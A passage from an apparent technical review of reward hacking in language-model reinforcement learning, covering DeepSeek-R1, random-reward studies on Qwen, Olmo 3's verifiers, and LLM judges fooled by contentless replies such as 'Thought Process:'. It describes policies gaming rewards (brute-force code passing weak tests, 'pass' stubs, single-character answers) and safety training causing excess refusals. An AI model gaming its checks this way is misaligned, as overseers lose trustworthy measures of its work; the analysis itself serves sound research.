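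The last round had 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used general prompts and preference rewards only in the final 400, because it had found that more steps with a preference reward "may lead to reward hacking". If the batch size stayed at 512, those steps covered about 205,000 rollouts, compared with 5.3 million in R1-Zero's training. The scores before and after the whole round were:

| Benchmark | Before the last round | Released R1 |
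|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (general answers) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IFEval (checkable constraints) | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1746 | 2029 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 66.9 | 63.7 |

The two largest percentage gains came on benchmarks that use a language model as the judge. Arena-Hard is an especially weak check, because DeepSeek labelled its preference pairs with the same instructions that the Arena-Hard judge receives. The two judges were different models (DeepSeek-V3 for the preference pairs, GPT-4 Turbo for Arena-Hard), but a policy that had learned to score well with one might well score well with the other. A week after its release, R1 also shared first place on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, in a ranking that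 adjusts for length and formatting. At least some of the improvement was therefore probably real, though the ranking covers only the finished model and doesn't measure how much the last round contributed.

The drop on Chinese SimpleQA is small, but DeepSeek linked R1's score to safety training. In January it wrote that R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on this test mainly because it refused some questions after that training, and that it could have scored above 70% without it. Under the published reward, a refusal to a safety prompt can earn a high safety score, and no helpfulness score offsets it. This could teach a policy to refuse too often, although DeepSeek may have wanted some of those refusals. The September version of the passage omits DeepSeek's explanation for the score.

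### A rising reward and a falling coding score

The new section on reward hacking consists of one paragraph and one graph. DeepSeek reports that it observed reward hacking when it used the helpfulness reward model. The graph covers about 700 steps of a training run and shows the reward rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, falls.

The two lines use different scales. The reward scale runs from 3 to 5 and the Codeforces scale from 0.28 to 0.36, where 0.36 means that 36% of single attempts solved the problem. The coding score therefore fell by no more than about 8 percentage points. That could still be more than a fifth of its starting level, but the crossing lines might make the drop look like a collapse.

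DeepSeek published the trend without any outputs, unlike the Tülu 3 report, which printed samples of nonsense but no graph of this kind. Readers therefore cannot see what DeepSeek's policy had learned to write. It might have flattered the user, added impressive formatting, or shortened its reasoning, and each would call for a different repair.

DeepSeek also does not identify the model or checkpoint in the graph, or say whether the run included reasoning prompts with rule-based rewards. The graph shows one run, without a repeat or a comparison run using a different reward. DeepSeek's main Codeforces evaluation used problems from ten contests and 16 attempts per problem, but DeepSeek does not say in the section whether the graph uses the same test.

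The choice of Codeforces is a larger problem, because the reward was supposed to measure helpfulness in general conversation and its training pairs contained no reasoning questions. A policy could become more helpful in conversation and still get worse at programming because the training no longer exercised that skill. The safety scores of Ai2's models may have fallen for a similar reason.

So the graph fits two explanations. The policy may have exploited flaws in the reward model, so that its chat answers got worse along with its programming. Or the reward model may have scored the chat answers accurately while the policy lost some of its programming skill. Human ratings of the chat answers at several points in the run would help distinguish the two. If the ratings fell while the reward rose, that would be the kind of over-optimization Gao and colleagues measured. DeepSeek's developers may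 have had such evidence, since they could read the outputs, but they did not publish it.

The released R1 did not show the same decline, and its Codeforces rating rose by 283 points during the last round. That gain may have come from the first 1,300 steps, which used only reasoning tasks. DeepSeek gives no score from the point where the preference rewards began. The result is at least consistent with DeepSeek's decision to stop after 400 steps with those rewards. That limit does not fix the reward, and neither does Ai2's choice of an early checkpoint.

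Outsiders cannot repeat the run exactly, because the release described in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* did not include the reward models or the preference pairs. A well-funded group could build something similar from the published judging instructions and the many settings that are public, but its reward model would be different and might have different flaws.

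### From a chat reward to a rule about reasoning

DeepSeek uses its experience with reward hacking to support a rule against neural reward models in reasoning tasks, but the graph comes from a run that used a reward model for conversation. Even if the policy in that run was exploiting the reward, that doesn't show that a policy would exploit a reward model trained to recognize correct mathematics.

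A mathematics problem usually has a definite answer, so developers can train a reward model on correct and incorrect solutions, measure its errors, and give it the known answer for comparison. The helpfulness model had none of these advantages because people disagree about which of two chat answers is more helpful, and there is no answer key.

The graph is weak evidence for the developers' rule, but the rule may well be correct. Any learned scorer can make mistakes on answers unlike its training data. The January preprint also stated the finding before DeepSeek published the graph, so the developers may have based it on other experiments, including those with process reward models.

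The practical case for rules is stronger. If a program can check a number against the known answer with little computation, there is little reason to replace it with a huge neural network that might be exploited. This argument applies only where such a program exists, so it does not extend to proofs, for which DeepSeek itself later used a learned verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2, or to creative writing. The September version of *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges this limit and calls large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks without a reliable reward an open challenge.

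DeepSeek still accepted models as graders in some cases. In its supplement, it describes two grading methods as robust against reward hacking. One is a rule, and the other is a language model that compares an answer with a known correct one. DeepSeek recommends the language model for answers of a phrase or a sentence.

Huang and colleagues found that crude tricks most easily fooled the judges that reasoned before giving a verdict, which casts doubt on that recommendation. In its published example prompt, DeepSeek asks DeepSeek-V3 to write an analysis before giving a verdict. But DeepSeek describes using this judge to select examples for fine-tuning, which is safer because the judge only filters the policy's answers, and the policy does not have thousands of further steps in which to adapt to the judge's mistakes. Success at filtering does not establish that the same judge would withstand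 reinforcement learning.

### Where the code tests came from

A rule-based reward for programming is only as reliable as its test cases. The platforms Codeforces and AtCoder do not publish their original tests, so DeepSeek made its own for 5,151 Codeforces problems and 2,504 AtCoder problems.

DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V2.5, an earlier model, write Python programs that generate test inputs for each problem. It requested large and awkward inputs, such as a very long string of one repeated character, to catch programs that are too slow as well as those that are wrong. DeepSeek then ran solutions known to be correct and discarded the tests they failed. From the remaining tests, it selected those that exposed errors in solutions known to be wrong.

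The second step directly tries to reduce false positives, but it can only select for mistakes found in the available wrong solutions. Contestants typically fail because their algorithm is too slow or they forgot a special case. A policy under training might find something else, such as a program that recognizes certain inputs and prints the expected answers, which the filter is not guaranteed to catch.

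It is also unclear how much of R1's reinforcement learning used these tests. DeepSeek describes them under the data for the first fine-tuning stage. For the reinforcement-learning data, it says only that contest problems had comprehensive hidden tests. Even if it used the same tests there, they would cover 7,655 of the 17,000 contest problems, which is less than half.

Each of the 8,000 bug-fixing tasks came with a report of the problem, the faulty code and unit tests, some or all of which the code failed. The corrected code had to pass them all. DeepSeek does not make clear whether the policy could see the tests. If it could, it might have learned to pass them without fixing the fault. DeepSeek wrote that it had not applied reinforcement learning extensively to software engineering, because running the evaluations took too long.

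### Paying for a single language

To stop R1 from mixing languages, DeepSeek added a third reward during reinforcement learning:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

A response written entirely in the right language earns 1, and one with a tenth of its words in another language earns 0.9. The January preprint of *DeepSeek-R1* states that this reward slightly reduced performance. The September version describes the experiment, in which DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model, already trained on R1's outputs, with and without the reward. The model gradually mixed languages more without the reward but stayed consistent with it. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and coding scores were slightly lower.

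DeepSeek deliberately accepted the loss because people find reasoning in one language easier to read. It had no reason to call the result reward hacking, since the policy did what the reward was meant to encourage.

GRPO's normalization makes such a small reward more powerful than it looks. Suppose 16 rollouts all solve a problem in the correct format. Fifteen use one language throughout and earn a language reward of 1, while the sixteenth contains a few foreign words and earns 0.98. The accuracy and format rewards are the same for all 16, so they cancel out when GRPO subtracts the group mean. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which is tiny because the rewards are nearly equal. The sixteenth rollout's advantage is −3.87, the same as if its answer had been the only wrong one of the 16.

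On problems that the policy always solves or always fails, the language reward can therefore influence training as much as a correct answer does on other problems. This might contribute to the lower coding scores, although DeepSeek did not test the idea. A minor reward needs as much care as the main one, because a flaw in it would receive full weight whenever the rollouts tied on everything else.

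### Peer review and a later critique

R1 was thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a *Nature* news report reprinted in *Scientific American*, says that DeepSeek responded to the referees by toning down language that made the model sound human and adding technical details about its training data and safety. The report does not mention reward hacking, so it is unclear whether a referee asked for the graph or DeepSeek added it on its own.

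The referees also asked whether R1 had learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek answered that it had not copied reasoning examples from them, but acknowledged that the base model's web data contained text written by other AI systems. The September version includes a test in which DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B. The trained model solved 22.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. Qwen2-Math-7B was released before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so the improvement could not have come from copying that model.

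Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, told Scientific American that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work suggested the recipe was probably good enough without OpenAI's examples. Those attempts support the claim that rule-based rewards can teach reasoning, but they do not test DeepSeek's claim about reward models, because the R1-Zero recipe does not involve training one.

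A later critique in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence* argues that the paper fell short of the standards for a major scientific publication. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a blog post about the critique, explains that the supplement gives the number of training problems but not their sources, how DeepSeek collected them, or whether they contain biases or copyrighted material. The critique also questions the safety tests, the peer review, and whether others can reproduce the work. It recommends independent audits and structured documentation of datasets.

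The complaint about sources is somewhat too broad, since DeepSeek names Codeforces, AtCoder and GitHub as sources for some of its programming data. It is fair for most of the other data, particularly the helpfulness pairs, whose prompts DeepSeek attributes only to public datasets and to users who agreed to share their data. DeepSeek does not appear to have published a reply. Better documentation would show what kinds of conversation the helpfulness reward model learned from, but an auditor would need the model itself to find out what, if anything, the policy in the graph exploited.

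## Meaningless rewards and Olmo 3, mid-2025 to early 2026

In June 2025, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), by a group from the University of Washington and Ai2, reported that random rewards raised a mathematics model's test score almost three quarters as much as correct rewards did. Rising benchmark scores can therefore be a misleading sign that verifiable rewards have taught the policy something, and Ai2 and DeepSeek had both treated them as such a sign. Several of the *Spurious Rewards* researchers also worked on Olmo 3, which Ai2 released in November 2025 and tested with random rewards as a check.

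### Random and wrong rewards

Shao and colleagues ran 300 steps of GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model that many academic groups use for this kind of research. Between runs, they changed only the rule that decided whether a rollout got a reward of 1 or 0. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| A rollout earned 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
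|---|---|
| its answer was correct | +29.1 |
| its answer matched the untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | +27.1 |
| its answer matched a chosen wrong answer | +24.1 |
| a virtual coin toss came up heads | +21.4 |
| it put anything in the box meant for the final answer | +13.8 |

For the third rule, they kept only the problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. They also tried giving the random reward with probabilities of 0.1%, 30% and 70%, and the model improved at different speeds but by about the same amount.

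Other models responded differently. OLMo 2 7B improved substantially only with correct rewards, and the Llama models mostly stayed the same or got worse with random and wrong ones. Two recently published training methods that had looked impressive on Qwen models often failed on other model families.

The gains also depended on the test. On AIME 2024, random and wrong rewards each added 10.2 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, whose problems were newer than the models' training data, every reward except the correct one changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

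This result weakens a common argument that a policy has not hacked its reward, namely that it must have learned the right thing because its test score went up. The result is not itself reward hacking, since no policy can exploit a random reward.

### How noise could raise a score

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often solves problems by writing Python code and predicting its output without running it, which Shao and colleagues call code reasoning. Before training, about 65% of the model's answers used code reasoning. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with the random or wrong rewards, about 90% or more of the answers used it.

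By a rough calculation from these figures, a shift from 65% to 90% code reasoning would raise the score from 49.4 to about 57.6 if accuracy within each style stayed the same. Even a shift to 100% would add only 11.5 points, about half the gain from random rewards. The rest of that gain must have come from something else, such as better accuracy within each style.

The June preprint left the exact mechanism open. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much one round of updates can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with probability 0.9 can never reach its upper limit, which would be 1.08, but it can fall to its lower limit of 0.72, where clipping blocks further reductions. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally on average, so this asymmetry favors whatever the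 model already does most often, which for Qwen was code reasoning.

Nathan Lambert, a co-author and the lead author of *Tülu 3*, described a test of this idea in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. The team ran the random-reward training without clipping, and the results supported the view that clipping raised the scores by making code reasoning more common. Lambert added that a buggy verifier could change a policy in a similar way. A developer might then see a benchmark improve and never find the bug.

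### Contamination as a rival explanation

Qwen2.5's training data may also have included the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the remaining text exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen completed none of the problems exactly and answered 2% correctly.

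They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized and trained Qwen on those. Correct rewards steadily improved the model. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding every wrong answer quickly damaged the model. They concluded that contamination was the main reason for the earlier results.

The evidence that Qwen had memorized test problems is strong. The arithmetic experiment is less decisive, because long calculations with awkward decimals differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new to the model. Writing code without running it may help a model organize a competition problem but not divide large numbers accurately. Random rewards could therefore fail on the arithmetic even if they had worked on the competition problems by encouraging the model to reason in code.

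*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found evidence for both accounts. After random-reward training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed signs of recalling memorized answers on MATH-500. It also improved slightly on LiveMathBench, and on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random, which suggests that it formatted its answers better or used a skill it already had. Qwen3-8B showed the same contamination pattern, but Llama and OLMo did not.

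In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that random rewards can help even without contamination. An October 2026 review, *Checking the Checkers*, lists clipping, contamination and the strength of the starting model as competing explanations. It calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

Qwen's starting score also depends heavily on the prompt. A follow-up paper, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. Wu and colleagues similarly found that much of the apparent gain from training came from the model getting used to the chat format. When an unsuitable prompt lowers the starting score, any reward can look useful.

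### Two curves that can mislead

The training reward, the other curve that developers usually watch, can also be misleading. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced some of the correct answers in the training data with the model's own most frequent wrong answers. For Llama on mathematics, the training reward rose almost identically regardless of how many answers were wrong, because the model was learning the wrong answers. Test performance suffered once at least half of the answers were wrong.

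A better test compares the real reward with a meaningless one on the same model. If both raise the score equally, the gain can't be credited to the real reward. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends running meaningless rewards as controls and testing on several model families. Ai2's earlier results are less exposed to this problem than most, because Ai2 worked with Llama and OLMo models, which gained little from meaningless rewards.

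### The rewards in Olmo 3

Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The Think models write long reasoning before they answer, while the Instruct models answer directly. Ettinger and colleagues trained both with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The published prompts for the last stage of the Think models, called Dolci-Think-RL, cover four domains:

| Domain | Prompts | How a rollout earned its reward |
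|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 30,186 | 1 if SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra, found the answer equal to the known one, otherwise 0 |
| Constraints | 30,186 | 1 if it satisfied every constraint, otherwise 0 |
| Code | 23,110 | The share of unit tests it passed, or 1 only if it passed them all |
| Chat | 21,387 | A score from 0 to 1 from an LM judge, Qwen3 32B, with or without a reference answer |

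The team experimented with both code rewards, and each has a drawback. If a problem has a yes-or-no answer and half the tests expect "yes", a program that only prints "yes" scores 0.5 under the first rule and 0 under the second. But on a hard problem, the second rule may give all eight rollouts 0, even if one is nearly right, and the policy then learns nothing from them.

Olmo 3's training code discards groups of rollouts with identical rewards and keeps drawing prompts until the batch is full. This saves computing power, but it gives false positives on hard problems more influence on training. When all eight rollouts fail, the code drops the group, but if the verifier wrongly accepts one of them, the group stays and the policy learns from that rollout.

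### Tests written by a language model

For a little over half of the code prompts, the developers had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rewrite the problem, solve it and write the tests. They kept the problem only if the solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and then deleted the tests it had failed.

The developer who led Olmo 3's post-training for code explains the reasoning in *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*. If most tests failed, the problem or the solution was probably bad, but if only a few failed, those tests were probably wrong.

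That guess is often sensible, but the filter cannot distinguish a wrong test from a correct one that exposes a mistake in the solution. Suppose GPT-4.1's solution works except when the input is empty, and 2 of its 20 tests use empty input. The solution passes 90% of the tests, so the filter keeps the problem but removes those two tests. The verifier will then accept any program that makes the same mistake. Unlike DeepSeek's filter, Olmo 3's had no second step that selected tests that exposed known wrong solutions, so it mainly protected against rejecting correct programs.

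In development runs described in the same post, scores rose on two simple coding benchmarks but stalled on LiveCodeBench, a harder one. The developer read the rollouts and found mostly brute-force programs, which try every possibility instead of using an efficient method. These programs finished in time on the tests GPT-4.1 had written, which were all short, but were too slow for LiveCodeBench's larger inputs.

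Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the task. If the problem required a fast program, the verifier was accepting wrong answers. If it required only a correct result, the policy met the requirement and the tests were too easy. Either way, the policy learned the weaker skill because the reward did not distinguish it from the stronger one.

The developer then switched to tests from real programming contests, some hundreds of megabytes in size. LiveCodeBench scores were still lower than hoped. Even training directly on the benchmark's problems failed to max out the score, so the 7B model's limits were also part of the problem. Fine-tuning on reasoning from a stronger model helped a lot, because the 7B model then sometimes produced efficient solutions that training could reinforce. The final mix included 3,000 prompts from the contest-based dataset.

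### Training without a KL penalty

Ettinger and colleagues removed the KL penalty and wrote that doing so "does not lead to over-optimization or destabilized training". A year earlier, the Tülu 3 developers had found nonsense outputs at β = 0.01. Many things had changed in between:

| | Tülu 3 experiments | Olmo 3 Think |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β | 0.1 down to 0.01, or 0.001 on GSM8K | None |
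| Algorithm | PPO, with a value network that started as a reward model | A modified GRPO without a value network |
| Prompts | One source at a time | Four domains together |
| Reward for answer quality | None on constraint prompts | LM judge on chat prompts |
| Starting model | Llama 3.1 after SFT and DPO | Olmo 3 after SFT and DPO on long reasoning |
| Length of run | About 13 passes over GSM8K | Less than one pass |

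The last entry comes from the published settings. The 7B Think model trained for 1,400 steps with 64 prompts per step, or 89,600 in total, and the 32B model for 750 steps with 128 prompts per step, or 96,000. Both totals are below the 104,869 prompts in the dataset. A policy has less chance to refine an exploit for a particular prompt if it trains on that prompt only once, although it can still learn an exploit that works on many prompts.

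Of these differences, the team tested the mix of prompts most directly. After SFT, they trained the 7B model on either constraint prompts alone or the full mix. With constraint prompts alone, higher IFEval scores came with lower AlpacaEval scores, as Pyatkin and colleagues had found. Ettinger and colleagues call this result over-optimization. With the full mix, the policy reached a similar IFEval score and kept its high AlpacaEval score. The team's statement about the KL penalty therefore holds for the full-mix run, but not for every run without the penalty.

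They credit the LM judge, which kept rewarding well-formed chat answers. But the judge scored only the chat prompts, and AlpacaEval also consists of ordinary chat requests. A policy could answer those well and still neglect the question whenever a prompt contains a checkable constraint, as did the model that filled its answer about flower prices with required words. Ruling that out would require rating the answers to the constraint prompts.

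The mixed run also earned lower training rewards in each domain than runs on that domain alone, without doing worse on the benchmarks. The team suggests that mixing may prevent "some degree of reward-hacking". That is plausible, but at any given step the policy in the mixed run had also trained less on each domain, and the curves alone don't show how much of the gap comes from fewer exploits and how much from less training.

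The Instruct models are a useful second case, because they too trained on a mix that included chat prompts and a judge. Their scores before and after reinforcement learning were:

| Benchmark | 7B Instruct | 32B Instruct (Olmo 3.1) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 20.4 → 32.5 | 23.3 → 57.9 |
| IFBench (unfamiliar constraints) | 29.3 → 32.3 | 36.3 → 39.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general answers) | 43.3 → 40.9 | 69.7 → 59.8 |
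| PopQA (factual questions) | 20.7 → 14.1 | 28.5 → 25.0 |
| Safety | 89.9 → 87.6 | 88.9 → 89.5 |

The 32B model lost about 10 points on AlpacaEval during this stage, while its mathematics score more than doubled. The drop shows that mixing domains did not preserve every ability, though it does not prove that the policy exploited a reward. Anyone who cares mainly about ordinary chat might reasonably prefer the model from before this stage.

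### A random-reward control on Olmo 3

The RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO and start reinforcement learning from the base model, as DeepSeek's R1-Zero did. Ai2 made them to study what reinforcement learning adds. For the mathematics version, the team collected about 13,300 problems and removed any that overlapped with the test sets or the base model's training data. With correct rewards, scores on AIME 2024 and 2025 rose quickly for a few hundred steps, then more slowly.

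The team then repeated the training with random rewards. No benchmark improved, and some got worse, which supports the claim that RL-Zero's gains came from the real reward. Shao and colleagues later recommended this control for general use.

Ettinger and colleagues also take the lack of improvement with random rewards as evidence that they had removed the test problems from the training data. That conclusion is less certain, because OLMo 2 7B had not improved with random rewards either. The Olmo models may instead lack a useful behavior for random rewards to amplify.

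The training settings are another possible explanation. For RL-Zero, the team lists one minibatch per batch, which normally means a single update for each set of rollouts. Clipping compares the new probabilities with the old ones, and these are equal at the start of a single update, so clipping does almost nothing. If the control used the same setting and clipping causes the effect, random rewards would not have helped even a contaminated model. It would be more convincing to add test problems to an Olmo model's training data on purpose and measure whether random rewards then raise its score. Ai2 has published enough for outsiders to try this.

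The first version of RL-Zero left answers that ran past the length limit out of training, so the policy received no penalty for them and its answers became longer on average. For Olmo 3.1, the team fixed this by including those answers, and also raised the limit from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens. The new version learned more slowly at first but reached a higher score. Tülu 3 had already penalized unfinished answers with a reward of −10.

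### Few exploits on record

Ettinger and colleagues report very little reward hacking and include no exploit like the nonsense in the Tülu 3 appendix. The brute-force programs are the most specific case from Olmo 3's development, and the account of how the policy learned to write them appeared in a personal blog post.

Before choosing a checkpoint, the developers tried it on informal questions, which they called a "vibe test", partly to catch problems that the benchmarks missed. They noticed undesirable behaviour in some Instruct models trained with different length limits, but did not describe it. Such a test could easily miss small exploits, especially ones that appear only on prompts with constraints or unit tests.

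Lambert has discussed gamed unit tests more generally. The summary of an interview in Latent Space's *The RLVR Revolution* gives the example of a model that inserts "pass", a Python statement that does nothing, where the program's logic should be. The example is a warning about code training, not a report of an incident in Olmo 3. A function containing only "pass" would fail any test that compares its output with a real answer, but the trick works if the tests check very little or the model can edit them.

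Outsiders can look for exploits that the developers missed. Ai2's public repository, described in *Welcome to Open Instruct*, contains the reinforcement-learning code, and Ettinger and colleagues list public training logs for the 7B and 32B models. Their curves for the 7B Think run show the reward rising across domains while the policy moves steadily away from its starting point, which can happen with or without exploits. Ai2's model card for a later model, Olmo 3.1 RL-Zero Code, still marks the logs "coming soon".

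### Three more weeks of training

In December 2025 Ai2 released Olmo 3.1. For the 32B Think model, the developers continued the same reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, according to Data Phoenix. Ettinger and colleagues report that a step typically took about 1,000 seconds, so the extension would have added roughly 1,800 steps to the original 750. The policy would then have made about three passes over the prompts.

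The extra training raised the model's IFEval score from 89.0 to 93.8 and its IFBench score from 47.6 to 68.1. Data Phoenix also reports gains of more than 5 points on AIME and 4 on a set of logic puzzles. The first run's short length is therefore probably not the main reason it avoided a collapse like Tülu 3's, although three passes are still far fewer than 13.

The gain of more than 20 points on IFBench is harder to interpret because IFBench does not measure answer quality. The model's AlpacaEval score of 69.1 covers only ordinary requests. The European Open Source AI Index's entry for *OLMo* lists this model as the family's final version, so it is a natural one for outsiders to examine.

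## Learned judges as rewards again, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025 DeepSeek advised against neural reward models for reasoning tasks, but by November it was using one to grade mathematical proofs. Meanwhile, Ai2 used an LM judge to grade Olmo 3's chat answers, and Moonshot AI had its Kimi K2 model grade its own work. They had few alternatives, because a program that compares numbers can't tell whether an essay answers its question.

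### What answer matching misses

Matching also fails on questions that do have a known answer. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers accepted only 78% of the correct answers on one of the harder mathematics sets, and 47% on a set of general science questions. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that even the checker the model's developers chose can misjudge unusually formatted answers and problems with several answers.

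These rejections slow training. Huang and colleagues built a hybrid verifier, in which a small language model re-examines only the answers that the rules reject. A 7B policy trained with it averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 for one trained with rules alone, but training took about a quarter longer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also found that a strong model-based verifier matters most when answers are hard to check.

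The hybrid accepts an answer if either the rules or the model accepts it, so the rules' near-perfect precision gives no protection when the model wrongly accepts an answer.

In DeepSeek's report *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out that flawed reasoning can reach a correct answer and that many proof problems have no final answer to match. Models rewarded for correct final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and often judged flawed proofs to be valid.

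### A judge that accepted "Thought process:"

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, report a training run that collapsed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with four rollouts per question. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each rollout with a reference answer and output YES or NO, and a YES earned a reward of 1. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence surged, despite a KL penalty with β = 0.01.

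On 5,000 other questions, the trained policy's entire response was "Thought Process:" in 94% of cases and "Let's solve this problem step by step." in another 3%. The judge marked about 90% of the responses correct. The policy had seen each training question only once, but it could still learn to exploit the judge because the same few words worked on almost any question.

Zhao and colleagues tested how common the weakness was by trying ten empty responses, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution", on questions from five datasets. None of these responses contained an answer, so any that a judge accepted was a false positive.

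| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier, trained to check answers | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM, trained to check answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
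| Master-RM 7B, the repaired judge | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders more than Qwen2.5-7B did on ordinary answers (a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.88 versus 0.80), but it accepted about five times as many empty answers.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution, ignoring the response. In support of this, removing the question from the judge's prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

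The repaired judge was trained on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 fragments labelled NO, each the first sentence of a solution written by GPT-4o-mini. It resisted all ten responses, none of which were in its training data, and still agreed with human graders. The repair is simple and useful, but a policy searching over thousands of steps might still find another exploit. A simple search for similar phrases had already turned up new ones that worked on GPT-4o.

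### More accurate, and easier to exploit

Huang and colleagues ran the corresponding training experiment with a deliberately improved judge. They fine-tuned a 1.5B model to check answers, which raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on the answers that rules reject. They then added the model to the hybrid verifier and trained a policy against that verifier. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o independently graded responses to 1,000 training questions.

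After about 450 steps, the training reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's grades fell, eventually steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish. Even the best checkpoint averaged 55.6 on the benchmarks, below the 57.3 reached with the same judge before fine-tuning.

The run with the untrained judge showed no visible hacking, although the judge accepted empty symbols 23.6% of the time in a separate test. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to find the flaw. If so, a training run without visible hacking is weak evidence that the judge would withstand a stronger policy.

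The two papers report very different results for large judges. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B accepted adversarial answers 1.2% of the time on average, while Zhao and colleagues measured 66.8%. The prompts, questions and tricks all differed, and removing the question showed how much the prompt alone can matter. A false-positive rate therefore applies to a judge and its prompt together, so developers need to test the exact combination they plan to use.

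Huang and colleagues recommend judges that give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning. One of these, xVerify-3B, stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades throughout a training run. But the judge in the collapsed run also gave only a YES or NO. xVerify, Multi-sub RM and Master-RM were also trained on labelled verdicts, so the short format is probably not enough by itself.

### Rubrics as rewards

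Many questions have no reference answer. For these, developers began to write a rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt, and to have a judge decide which criteria a response meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses 7 to 20 criteria per question. An essential criterion, worth 5 points, might require the response to name a certain CT scan as the most sensitive test for ureteric stones. Optional criteria are worth 1 or 2 points, and common mistakes carry negative weights.

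When all the weights are positive, the reward is

reward = weight of the criteria the judge credits / total weight

A rubric is easier to inspect than a single overall score because a developer can see which criteria earned credit. However, the judge may credit a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something that matters.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested for both in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each domain they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The four runs differed only in their prompts and judge.

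A reference panel of three newer models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded responses, but its grades were not used in the reward. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both domains.

### Measuring exploitation

As training proceeds, the judge credits more criteria, some because the responses have improved and some because the policy has found the judge's mistakes. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 steps apart on 300 test prompts and looked only at criteria that the judge credited at the later checkpoint but not at the earlier one. They counted a new credit as incorrect if all three panel members rejected it. Then

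exploitation rate = weight of incorrect new credits / weight of all new credits

If the judge newly credits criteria worth 20 points and the whole panel rejects 8 points' worth, the rate is 40%.

| Training judge and domain | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
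| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

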